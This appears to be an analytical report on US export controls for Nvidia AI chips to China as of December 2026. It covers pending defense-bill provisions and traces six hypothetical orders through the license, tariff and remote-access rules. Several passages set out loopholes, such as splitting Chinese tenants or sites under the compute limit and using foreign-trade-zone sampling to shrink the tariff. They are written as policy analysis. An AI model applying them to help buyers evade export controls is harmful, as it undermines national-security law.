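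A president who wanted the sale would veto the resolution. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they could need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales, and none has blocked a sale.

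The notice might have more effect than the vote. The licenses BIS granted by May 2026 covered an average of about 42,000 chips each, but the public didn't learn the total until November. The House bill would have given committee staff notice of each sale a month before approval, so they could have looked into the little-known companies named as installers.

Most of the bargaining over arms sales takes place before the formal notice. The State Department shows the committees a planned sale in confidence, usually 20 to 40 days before the notice, and generally waits if a committee leader objects. Khawam thought this informal process made the system work, and doubted that an administration opposed to the chip bill would cooperate in the same way. The process isn't binding even for weapons, and in February 2025 the administration went ahead with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel despite a committee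 leader's objection.

### The Senate bill: which chips China could not buy

Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, who had sponsored the failed GAIN AI Act, introduced S. 4456 on April 30 with four colleagues. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) has the same two tiers and 30-day notice as the House bill, but no procedure for a joint resolution. Congress could still pass a law against a sale.

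Both bills would put the license requirement for covered chips, including the headquarters test, into statute. The requirement would apply to China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, plus any other countries in Country Group D:5 that the Secretary of State designates.

BIS would have to refuse every license for a "restricted" chip. A data-center chip is restricted if it meets any of these conditions:

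- a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 21,000
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21
- a first sale after January 1, 2026, and a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 2,400 with a density of 1.6 or more, or at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 or more

The figure of 21,000 matches the limit in the H200 rule. As in the 2023 rule, the density condition stops a seller from evading the ban by dividing a chip into smaller ones. The B200 has roughly 1,600 square millimeters of silicon and a density of about 22, and half of the chip would have the same density. The last condition is meant to stop companies from designing new chips just below the ban's limits.

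The last three chips in the table are hypothetical.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Treatment under S. 4456 as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | License possible after notice |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | License possible after notice |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 22 | Banned |
| Half a B200 | about 18,000 | about 22 | Banned |
| H200 with faster memory, launched in 2026 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Banned |
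| New chip with the H20's specifications | 2,368 | 2.9 | License possible after notice |

The last row shows a gap in the ban on new chips. The ban uses only TPP and performance density, the two measures that Nvidia designed the H20 to satisfy, although Khawam wrote that companies could not design future chips around the rules. The bill also has the GAIN AI Act's memory test, but a chip that meets only that test needs a license and is not banned. Nvidia could therefore design a new chip for China with little computing power and very fast memory, although Commerce would have to notify Congress before licensing it.

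S. 4456 would also have canceled all existing licenses for covered chips going to countries of concern. About 750,000 of the chips approved by May were probably still undelivered and would have lost their licenses. BIS would then have had to refuse every new application within one business day. This freeze would have ended two weeks after the administration gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy." The bill set no deadline for that document, so the freeze could have lasted weeks or years, depending on how quickly Commerce wrote it.

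The bill kept the GAIN AI Act's exemption for trusted American cloud companies. It exempts them from two sections of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), including the main license requirement for covered chips. BIS added section 744.24, which limits renting to Chinese companies, seven months later, so the bill as introduced would not exempt trusted companies from that limit.

### From the seller's certification to the government's

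The version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that Senator Jim Banks placed in the Senate's defense bill in July differs from S. 4456. In *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), he described an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips and new certifications for the rest, and said the act would codify the H200 rule. The table compares that rule with both versions of the act.

| | H200 rule, January 2026 | S. 4456, April 2026 | Defense bill version, as Banks described it in July |
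|---|---|---|---|
| Who certifies | The seller | Commerce, in coordination with other agencies | Commerce |
| To whom | BIS | Two congressional committees | Congress |
| American supply | Enough of the product, and no delay to American orders beyond normal lead times | No adverse impact on the availability of covered chips and their major components to "United States persons" | Exports do not undermine American supply |
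| Factories and memory | No diversion of foundry capacity | Names high-bandwidth memory but not foundries | No diversion of global foundry capacity |
| Military use | No military, intelligence or weapons use | "Verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to ensure that the buyer gives no such support | No violation of existing controls on users and uses |
| Remote access | Seller lists certain users and excludes barred ones | No certification | Exports do not facilitate access by unauthorized parties |
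| Quantity | At most half of American shipments | Commerce reports the number, with no limit | No limit mentioned |
| Laboratory test | Required | None | None mentioned |

The bills would codify only part of the H200 rule. Neither S. 4456 nor Banks's description includes the cap or the laboratory tests, so a later administration could drop them. The bills would not repeal the rule, however. While it remained in force, the seller would certify to BIS, and Commerce would then certify to Congress.

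The supply certification in S. 4456 is stricter than the one the seller makes under the H200 rule. It makes no allowance for normal lead times, so it would be just as strict if a shortage slowed every delivery. It also protects American companies wherever they use the chips, including in a data center in Malaysia, which the H200 rule does not cover. And it names high-bandwidth memory, so a memory shortage counts. Commerce would therefore find it harder to certify sales of newly made H200s than of those already in stock.

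Another clause, which has no counterpart in the H200 rule, could block almost all sales. Commerce would have to certify that a sale does not harm the American lead over China in total installed computing power. No sale would pass a literal reading of this test, because every exported chip adds to China's total. A lenient official could decide that 10,000 chips make no real difference to the lead.

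The clause on military use may matter most for the large Chinese buyers. S. 4456 would require Commerce to state that the US government has no information indicating that the buyer has supported China's military, directly or indirectly. Commerce would find that hard to state for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, the four buyers on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. In the July version, as Banks described it, the clause covers only whether a sale violates existing controls. The Pentagon's list is not one of those controls, so Commerce could still approve a sale to Tencent.

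Moving the duty to the government addresses one weakness of the H200 rule, because officials can ask suppliers about production plans that Nvidia cannot see. BIS can already do that, but S. 4456 would also make it accountable for the result to the committees, which would receive the application, the proposed conditions and the analysis behind each certification.

The government may not be a stricter judge than the seller. Nvidia profits from a sale, but the administration also collects a 25 percent tariff on each H200 and has argued that selling the chips serves American interests. A seller can face penalties for a knowingly false certification, while an overly optimistic official would mostly face questions from Congress. American buyers probably could not sue, because S. 4456 would add the certification to the part of the 2018 export control law that is exempt from most court challenges.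 The committees would have to enforce the test through hearings, subpoenas and control over Commerce's budget.

### The Chip Security Act: finding out where chips are

The Chip Security Act addresses smuggling. In a December 4 report on the negotiations, Eastland wrote that the version in the defense bill would make Commerce require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion to countries such as China. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, an earlier text offered by Representative Bill Huizenga, would have had the government first assess which mechanisms could work.

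One method relies on the speed of light. A secure server in Singapore sends a signal to a chip and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is no more than 100 kilometers away:

200,000 km/s × 0.001 s ÷ 2 = 100 km

A chip in Johor, just across the strait, can pass that test, but one in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. Officials can use slow replies to decide which chips to investigate, though a slow reply does not prove that a chip has moved, since networks also cause delays.

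Today BIS relies on licenses, suppliers' checks and a small number of officers who visit data centers. A location signal would come from the chip itself, so an empty server with a genuine sticker could not produce it. Tracking could also cover places where BIS requires no license, such as Switzerland. It would not show who is using a chip over a network. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, and officials would then know that the signal had stopped but not where the chip was.

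The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, quoted the warning in Townhall. Nvidia weakened that argument on November 30, when it announced that it would require neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report a processor's location for government audits. This shows that tracking willing customers is feasible. It is less clear whether tracking works against a customer that wants to cheat. The assessment in Huizenga's version could have addressed that question before companies had to comply.

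### The MATCH Act: chipmaking equipment

The MATCH Act concerns the machines that Chinese factories need to make their own processors. American officials would first negotiate with allies, mainly the Netherlands and Japan, to align their controls with American ones. If that failed, the administration would have to impose American controls on the foreign companies directly. BIS extended its authority over some foreign-made equipment in 2024, and the act would widen those restrictions and require the government to pursue them.

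An earlier text would have barred companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits onto silicon, from servicing restricted equipment already in China. The negotiated version, as Eastland described it, would instead let them do so with US permission. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, so the effect depends on how often BIS grants permission. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

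The MATCH Act affects the case for the chip ban, though it would not give any American buyer priority. If China cannot buy Blackwells, it has more reason to build its own chips, and the act would make that harder.

### Arguments against the bills

The most persuasive objection to a ban is that it would give Huawei a protected home market, where it can improve its chips and earn the money to compete abroad. Tiahrt wrote that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. That growth is weak evidence against a ban, because it happened while BIS was licensing H200s and the Chinese government was already protecting Huawei's market by keeping most of them out.

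Supporters answer that Chinese companies cannot make enough good chips to replace American ones. *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a statement by FDD Action, an advocacy group that backs the bill, cited Chris McGuire's estimate that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. It also warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. Nvidia had delivered only a small fraction of that number by December, so the warning describes what the H200 policy might allow.

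Tiahrt also compared the bills with a 1998 defense law he had voted for, which made commercial satellites subject to the same export rules as missiles. Congress passed it after reports that American companies had helped China's rocket program. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and Congress took nearly 15 years to reform the law. The comparison fits the Chip Security Act better than the chip ban. The satellite rules burdened sales to friendly countries, as the Chip Security Act might, and gave those customers a reason to buy elsewhere. The chip ban applies only to countries of concern and their companies, and the version in the defense bill expires unless Congress extends it.

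Khawam used the same 1998 satellite law to answer a constitutional objection. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had endorsed a social media post that called the House bill an attack on presidential authority. But the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and presidents control exports under laws that Congress passed. Congress took back some of that authority when it passed the satellite law.

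Khawam was more critical of the ban itself. He saw a strong case for reviewing Blackwell sales one by one, like arms sales, because a ban can outlast the circumstances that justified it. The 18-month limit partly addresses his concern, but it also weakens the protection supporters wanted. If the 18 months began with the president's signature in late December 2026, the ban would end around June 2028, about seven months before Trump leaves office.

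Opponents also campaigned less openly. Shortly before the House committee's vote in January, about a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks on the bill within two days, and two of them made the same typo. Some called the bill a Democratic plan, although a Republican chairman had written it. Mast blamed Nvidia, but nobody has shown that the company paid for the posts.

### Where the bills stand

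Congressional leaders chose the defense bill because Trump would find it hard to veto. Mast and Huizenga offered their bills as amendments to the House version in June, but the version the House passed 216 to 212 on July 22 contained no comparable provisions, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

In July, Senate leaders instead put all three bills into the manager's amendment, a package of changes backed by senior senators. Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news report that he reposted, said this version cut the chip ban from two years to 18 months. Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's defense bill that month over the war in Iran and the cost. As late as November 23, the chip ban was still part of a proposed amendment, although news reports often say that the bill "includes" the three measures.

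The scandal over Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy then gave the bills new momentum. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work for the provisions, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune called new limits very likely. The White House, which had lobbied against the GAIN AI Act a year earlier, helped with the drafting. Mast said on November 9 that it had added provisions against Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centers, according to The Korea Times (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*). If enacted, the added provisions could strengthen BIS's disputed authority for its November rule, much as the separate Remote Access Security Act would. The added provisions apparently do not cover servers in the United States.

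Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, gave his approval on December 3, shortly before Huang testified to the committee. Huang told the senators that the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, which would have given those companies first claim on the chips. Huang said he did not know the bill's details.

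Eastland's sources said the three bills had changed little in the negotiations, but as of December 5 negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. The table separates the bills as introduced, what reporters and sponsors have described, and the rules in force.

| | Introduced or earlier text | Defense bill, as described | In force on December 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
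| Blackwell sales to China | Ban with no end date (S. 4456) | Ban for at least 18 months | BIS presumes denial |
| H200 sales to China | Commerce certifies to Congress 30 days before approval (S. 4456) | Commerce certifies to Congress | Seller certifies to BIS |
| Chinese companies renting chips abroad | No license requirement (S. 4456) | New restrictions, wording unpublished | License required above 12 million TPP per data center |
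| Tracking of exported chips | Begins with a government assessment (Huizenga's amendment) | Location tracking or inventory monitoring | No general requirement |
| Servicing of restricted chipmaking equipment in China | Ban for foreign companies such as ASML | American permission required | Existing BIS and allied controls |

It is not known whether the final text cancels existing H200 licenses, lets Congress block individual sales by joint resolution, or keeps the exemption for trusted American companies.

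Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 percent. He said this before Scott's approval became public, so the odds have probably improved.

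The remaining risks have little to do with chips. In July, the House arranged to attach a voter identification bill that Senate Republican leaders said they lacked the votes to pass, according to Lee (2026) in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. Yeni Şafak reported in *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* that twelve senators, including Warren, were also asking leaders to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel.

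## December 2026: six orders traced through all the rules

As of December 5, 2026, an order for Nvidia's AI chips can fall under four sets of rules: the license requirements for certain countries and for Chinese-owned buyers, the January rule on the H200, the 25 percent tariff, and the November rule on remote access. The government wrote these rules at different times and for different purposes, so tracing particular orders is the easiest way to see how they combine.

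The six orders below are invented and date from early December. Nvidia is the seller, an H200 costs $27,000, and none of the buyers is on the Entity List. The review policies come from the rules and law firms' analyses of them. The likely outcomes are inferences from those policies and the record of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) so far.

### Order 1: H200s from the United States to Hangzhou

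A cloud company in Hangzhou orders 20,000 H200s, which Nvidia brings from Taiwan through the United States. Their aggregate total processing performance (TPP) is:

20,000 × 15,832 ≈ 317 million

The H200 is below both limits in the January rule, and the chips leave the United States for an end user in China. BIS therefore reviews the application case by case if Nvidia makes the required certifications, including the US-supply test. Nvidia also owes the tariff, which is $6,750 a chip, or $135 million in total.

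The cap on exports might leave no room for this order. Estimates of the cap run from 787,500 H200s to about 1 million, and BIS had already approved almost 880,000 chips by May. If officials count approved chips, 20,000 more may not fit. But the regulation caps exported chips, and Nvidia has exported fewer than BIS approved. Suppose it sold 130,000 and another 600,000 really are waiting in Hong Kong. Even the lowest estimate of the cap would then leave room for 57,500 more.

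BIS could grant this license, most easily for chips that Nvidia already has in stock. Delivery is less likely, because Nvidia stopped shipping licensed H200s to China in November and the Chinese government had let in only a few.

### Order 2: the same H200s straight from Taiwan

Nvidia now sends the same 20,000 chips directly from Taiwan to Hangzhou. They never enter the United States, but the foreign direct product rule still brings them under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In January the Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for reexports to China, "including exports from abroad."

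Nvidia owes no tariff on this shipment. It also has no reason to certify anything about American supply, because the certifications serve only to qualify an application for case-by-case review. BIS would almost certainly refuse the license.

This order involves the same chips and buyer as the order that passes through the United States, and it has the same effect on American customers. Sending the chips through the United States lets an American laboratory test them and the government collect $135 million, but it doesn't help a customer in Texas who is waiting for a delivery.

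### Order 3: Blackwells to Hangzhou

The Hangzhou company orders 5,000 B200s, with an aggregate TPP of 180 million. The B200 exceeds both limits in the January rule, so BIS presumes denial whether the chips leave from Texas or Taiwan, and no certification by Nvidia can change that. The B200 is also above both of the tariff's performance ranges. BIS would refuse this order too, especially since President Trump has said that China should not get Blackwells.

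A refusal protects American supply better than any certification could, though it doesn't reserve the 5,000 chips for any particular buyer. BIS wrote its supply test only for chips below the H200 rule's limits. If officials made an exception, for instance as part of a trade deal, Nvidia could sell China the chip that American customers want most without certifying that those customers had enough, unless the license required it.

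### Order 4: Blackwells for a Malaysian data center with one large Chinese tenant

A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent orders 10,000 B200s for a data center in Johor. It plans to rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese company:

- the whole order: 10,000 × 36,000 = 360 million TPP
- the tenant's share: 2,000 × 36,000 = 72 million TPP

The tenant's share is six times the remote-access limit of 12 million. Nvidia therefore needs one license because of the tenant and another because the chips are going to Malaysia. Legal 500 confirms that the country requirement applies in addition to the control on data centers. BIS reviews both license applications case by case.

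For the country license, BIS weighs national security and Malaysia's own export controls but not American supply, according to National Law Review. BIS has published no factors for the remote-access license. Nvidia can ship directly from Taiwan, so it owes no tariff.

BIS now applies its older headquarters test when a Chinese company uses more than half of a data center's computing power, and then normally presumes denial. The tenant in Johor uses only 20 percent, or 2,000 of the operator's 10,000 chips. If the operator had ordered 3,000 chips, the same tenant would use 67 percent. The operator needs at least 4,000 chips to keep the tenant's share at or below half. It can therefore get a more favorable review by buying more Blackwells than it otherwise would, while American customers in the queue would want it to buy fewer. BIS has not discussed this effect, which follows from the arithmetic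 of the test.

How the tenant pays could matter too. BIS also applies the older test when a Chinese company buys chips "directly or indirectly," as quoted by Holland & Knight. If the tenant paid in advance for its 2,000 chips and the operator used the money to buy them, officials could argue that the tenant bought them indirectly, whatever its share of the site.

The outcome is uncertain, though Legal 500 takes case-by-case review to mean that BIS is open to granting licenses. Running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 2,000 B200s would need about 21 months to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the tenant could train a substantial model but not keep up with developers who have much larger clusters. The operator would probably get its chips sooner if it cut the tenant to 333 B200s, the most that fit under the limit, because it would then need only the license for Malaysia.

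Chips already in transit on November 19 can still arrive without the new licenses if delivery is complete within 30 days, as A&O Shearman explains. Operators whose shipments meet that December 19 deadline avoid both new requirements.

### Order 5: the same data center with several small Chinese tenants

The Johor operator drops its large tenant and rents 300 B200s to each of five Chinese companies. Each company gets 10.8 million TPP, just under the limit, but together they get 54 million.

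Nvidia still needs a license because the chips are going to Malaysia. It may also need one for remote access, depending on whether BIS adds the tenants together, as WilmerHale reads the rule, or gives each company its own limit, as Katten reads it. The other summaries differ in the same way. National Law Review refers to access for "a company," while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) refers to "companies."

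If the limit applies to each company separately, the operator could rent 300 chips to each of 33 Chinese tenants, and Nvidia would need no remote-access license. Together the tenants would use 9,900 of the operator's 10,000 B200s, about 30 times the limit, which BIS can hardly have intended. The older test might not apply either. As Holland & Knight quote it, BIS asks whether "an entity of concern" is the exclusive or primary user, and each tenant would use only 3 percent of the site.

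The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. Adding the tenants together fits that purpose much better, so a careful seller would apply for both licenses.

The dispute has less effect in Malaysia than elsewhere because BIS has to review this order anyway and can ask who will rent the chips. If the data center were in Japan, Nvidia would not need a country license, and officials might never learn about the five tenants under Katten's reading.

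Whether an order exceeds the limit can also depend on how the chips are grouped for rental. Nvidia sells many B200s in racks of 72, and each rack has a TPP of about 2.6 million, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). At most four racks fit under the limit. A tenant that needs 300 chips but can rent only whole racks has to take five, with 360 chips and almost 13 million TPP, which exceeds the limit even on Katten's reading. A tenant that rents eight-chip servers can take 38 of them, or 304 chips, and stay below it.

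BIS may treat five small tenants more favorably than one large one, because 300 B200s would need almost 12 years for the training run that 2,000 could finish in 21 months. This is a guess about how officials will use their discretion.

### Order 6: Blackwells for an American company's data center in Malaysia

An American cloud company orders 10,000 B200s for its own data center in Johor and has no Chinese customers there. The requirement for Malaysia does not apply to American-owned recipients, so Nvidia can ship immediately. Nvidia must report the sale by the first business day of the following month, which is January 4 for chips shipped on December 7.

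If the company later rents 2,000 of the chips to a Chinese customer, it will need the same remote-access license as the Malaysian operator. Until then, no official has to approve anything. Nvidia owes no tariff on chips that it ships directly, and it doesn't have to certify that American customers have enough. The order will almost certainly go ahead, even if a data center in Ohio is waiting for the same chips.

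### The six orders compared

| Order | Aggregate TPP | Licenses required | Review policy | US-supply test | 25% tariff | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 20,000 H200s from the United States to Hangzhou | 317 million | For China, and apparently for remote access | Case by case | Yes | Yes, $135 million | License possible, delivery unlikely for now |
| 2. The same chips from Taiwan to Hangzhou | 317 million | Same as order 1 | Presumption of denial | No | No | Refusal |
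| 3. 5,000 B200s to Hangzhou | 180 million | Same as order 1 | Presumption of denial | No | No | Refusal |
| 4. 10,000 B200s to a Malaysian company, with 2,000 for one Chinese tenant | 360 million, including 72 million for the tenant | For Malaysia and for remote access | Case by case | No | No | Uncertain |
| 5. 10,000 B200s to the same company, with 300 for each of five Chinese tenants | 360 million, including 54 million for the tenants | For Malaysia, and for remote access if BIS adds the tenants together | Case by case | No | No | Uncertain, but probably better than order 4 |
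| 6. 10,000 B200s to an American company in Malaysia, with no Chinese tenants | 360 million | None, but monthly reports | | No | No | Nvidia ships without waiting |

The rules treat the Hangzhou and Johor orders oddly differently. BIS presumes it will deny a Chinese company a license to buy even one B200, whether at home or in Malaysia, but if the same company wants to rent 2,000 in Johor, BIS reviews the request case by case. A rented chip is easier to take back than one in Hangzhou, which may justify treating the two somewhat differently. But training a model takes months, and the company can keep the finished model after the lease ends.

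### Two licenses for the same data center

BIS apparently also requires a remote-access license for the orders to Hangzhou. According to National Law Review, the November limit applies to data centers in "any destination worldwide," which includes China. If the Hangzhou company rents 20,000 H200s to Chinese customers, that is about 26 times the limit. Nvidia could presumably cover both requirements in one application. The remote-access requirement is an inference from the wording, and BIS may never have meant the limit to apply to data centers in China, where a license was already necessary.

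The overlap could create a conflict for Blackwells, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes denial under the license requirement for China but promises case-by-case review under the remote-access rule. In January, BIS specified that if an application meets the criteria of several review policies, the policy for covered chips applies. BIS amended the same part of the EAR in November. If it kept the January provision, the presumption of denial prevails. Even if it didn't, officials could refuse the sale under the stricter policy.

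A similar uncertainty affects Chinese-owned data centers abroad. A&O Shearman describes the review policy after November as case-by-case for certain weaker chips going to China "or entities headquartered in such jurisdictions." Taken literally, that would let Alibaba seek H200s for a data center in Malaysia on the same terms as for one in Hangzhou. Under the January text, BIS explicitly presumes denial for Alibaba in Malaysia. The law firm's phrase is probably a simplification, but earlier applications covered more than a million chips, so Chinese companies have good reason to ask BIS about it.

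### Three ways to check the same customers

For the Johor data center, Nvidia has to find out whether the buyer has a Chinese parent, how much TPP Chinese customers can use, and whether any of them uses more than half of the site. The answers come from the same customer records, but each can lead to a different review policy. Nvidia also told data center operators in November that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. The Johor operator with one large tenant easily meets Nvidia's condition, although it exceeds the BIS limit six times over.

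The rules for Hangzhou and Johor also differ in which remote users they cover. For the H200s in Hangzhou, the Bureau of Industry and Security wants a list of intended users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. In Johor, the November limit covers companies from anywhere in Country Group D:5 or Macau. A customer from Myanmar, which is in D:5 but not among the eight places, counts toward the limit in Johor but does not have to be listed for Hangzhou.

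For the most worrying customers, the rule for data centers inside China is the stricter one. A company on the Entity List may not have remote access to even one of the licensed H200s in Hangzhou. Section 744.24 of the EAR, which contains the November limit, treats Chinese companies the same whether or not they are on the Entity List. A listed company could therefore apparently rent 300 B200s in Japan without anyone needing a license under that section. BIS might invoke other controls, for instance by arguing that the renter is an end user of the chips, but its long-standing advice on cloud computing would make that difficult.

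### Chips that fit one definition and not another

The tariff and the H200 rule cover different chips, although Morgan Lewis describes the two thresholds as the same. The November rule uses a third definition. It covers every chip in classification 3A090 except separately sold memory, along with servers that contain those chips.

Because the H20 is not in that classification, a Malaysian operator with no Chinese parent could apparently buy 10,000 H20s without a license and rent them all to one Chinese company. Their aggregate TPP of 23.7 million is twice the remote-access limit, but none of it counts toward that limit. This may matter in practice because Nvidia had a large unsold stock of H20s in mid-2025.

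### Can a seller test the chips without paying the tariff?

A seller can avoid the tariff on H200s bound for China if it keeps them in a foreign-trade zone and exports them from there. The EAR treat goods in such a zone as being in the United States, so the shipment should still count as an export from the United States and qualify for case-by-case review.

The laboratory test makes this harder because the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the laboratory to work "in the customs territory of the United States," and customs law treats a foreign-trade zone as outside that territory. A test inside the zone therefore does not appear to qualify.

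But BIS lets the laboratory test a representative sample. If the laboratory picked 200 of the 20,000 chips for Hangzhou and Nvidia took only those out of the zone, the tariff would be $1.35 million (200 × $6,750) instead of $135 million.

Neither BIS nor the customs service has approved such an arrangement, which depends on reading together a tariff and an export rule written by different officials. BIS could also refuse the license. If Nvidia tried it, the government would have to decide how much the January policy was meant to ensure testing rather than raise revenue.

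### No supply test for third countries

Of the six orders, only the H200s that pass through the United States have to meet a US-supply test. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the certifications for exports to end users in China or Macau, and the factors for the Malaysian license do not include US supply. Officials may still consider it, since a domestic shortage of AI chips could count as a national security concern, but they are not required to, and Nvidia does not have to give them the data.

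Shipments to third countries can take just as much from American customers. A B200 uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory and an H200 uses six:

- 20,000 H200s for Hangzhou: 120,000 stacks
- 10,000 B200s for Johor: 80,000 stacks

The Johor order thus uses two thirds as much memory, and it also takes finished Blackwells, which American companies are waiting for. A late delivery in Ohio can stop the H200s for Hangzhou but not the B200s for Johor, even if a Chinese company will use 2,000 of the B200s.

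One reason to exempt third countries from the supply test is that the administration wants allies and partners to build on American chips, and testing every foreign order would put all of them behind American customers. That reason is weakest for the chips in Johor that a Chinese tenant will use. BIS could have required a supply certification for the remote-access license, as it did for the H200.

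### Dividing chips among sites

A Chinese company that wants 2,000 B200s can also spread them over several data centers. Seven sites would be enough:

2,000 ÷ 7 ≈ 286 chips, or about 10.3 million TPP per site

Because BIS adds linked sites together, Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. An operator that did this properly could probably serve the company from seven sites without a remote-access license, though not for training one large model.

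If the sites were in Malaysia, BIS would review each shipment of chips and might notice that the same customer appeared seven times. It would not review shipments to Japan or Switzerland. A customer using seven unrelated operators would be even harder to detect, because each operator has to check only its own customers.

### Chinese tenants in the United States and the export cap

National Law Review confirms that the November rule does not cover data centers in the United States. The January rule caps H200 exports to China based on how many Nvidia has shipped to customers in the United States "for end use in the United States." Suppose an American cloud company buys 2,000 H200s for its data center in Virginia and rents them all to a company in Hangzhou. If those chips count toward the US total, the cap on exports to China rises by 1,000. The cloud company's order would also have priority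 over Chinese orders under the supply test, even though a Chinese company would be using the chips.

BIS could answer that the end use is in China. The January rule supports that view by describing people who rent computing power as "remote end users." But BIS has not said where a rented chip's end use takes place or how Nvidia should find out what its American customers do with their H200s. Nvidia probably counts every chip it delivers to an American data center.

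### How Commerce can approve a buyer on the Pentagon's list

If the Hangzhou buyer were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, as Alibaba is, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could still review the H200 order case by case. In its January rule, BIS excludes companies on the Entity List, companies under certain sanctions, and "military end users" from such review, but it does not mention the Pentagon's list.

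The Pentagon and BIS also use different definitions. Under the 2021 defense law that created the list, the Pentagon can name a commercial company for contributing to China's defense industry through programs that combine civilian and military technology. Under the EAR, a company outside the armed forces, police and intelligence services is a military end user if its activities are intended to support military uses. The Pentagon can therefore conclude that a cloud company contributes to the defense industry, while BIS concludes that the same company wants 20,000 H200s for an online shop.

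A seller still cannot safely ignore the list, because a listing is evidence that a buyer may serve the military. Nvidia should at least ask a listed buyer which part of the company will use the chips and who else can log in to them. For chips inside China, the answers would come mainly from the buyer.

### Which orders the defense bill would change

The bill would most clearly affect the order of Blackwells for Hangzhou. BIS can now license that sale without asking Congress, despite its presumption of denial. Under the bill, BIS could not license it for at least 18 months after enactment.

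For the H200s that pass through the United States, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that exports do not undermine American supply. If the final text canceled existing licenses, as the Senate bill introduced in April would have done, the Hangzhou company would have to start again even if it already had a license.

BIS would probably still refuse the direct shipment from Taiwan. But the certification, as Senator Banks described it, depends on the chip and the destination, not the route. If BIS later dropped its requirement to send the chips through the United States, the supply test would probably still apply, while the tariff would not.

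The new provisions on overseas data centers would cover the Malaysian company and its Chinese tenants, but their wording is unpublished. Congress could use the provisions to settle whether BIS counts five tenants together. All three Malaysian orders would also be subject to location tracking or inventory monitoring.

No published description of the bill extends the supply certification to chips that a non-Chinese company buys for Malaysia. The American cloud company might gain some protection if negotiators kept the wording of the April bill, whose supply test covered American companies wherever they use their chips. Commerce would then have to consider whether H200s for Hangzhou would delay the company's Blackwells for Johor.
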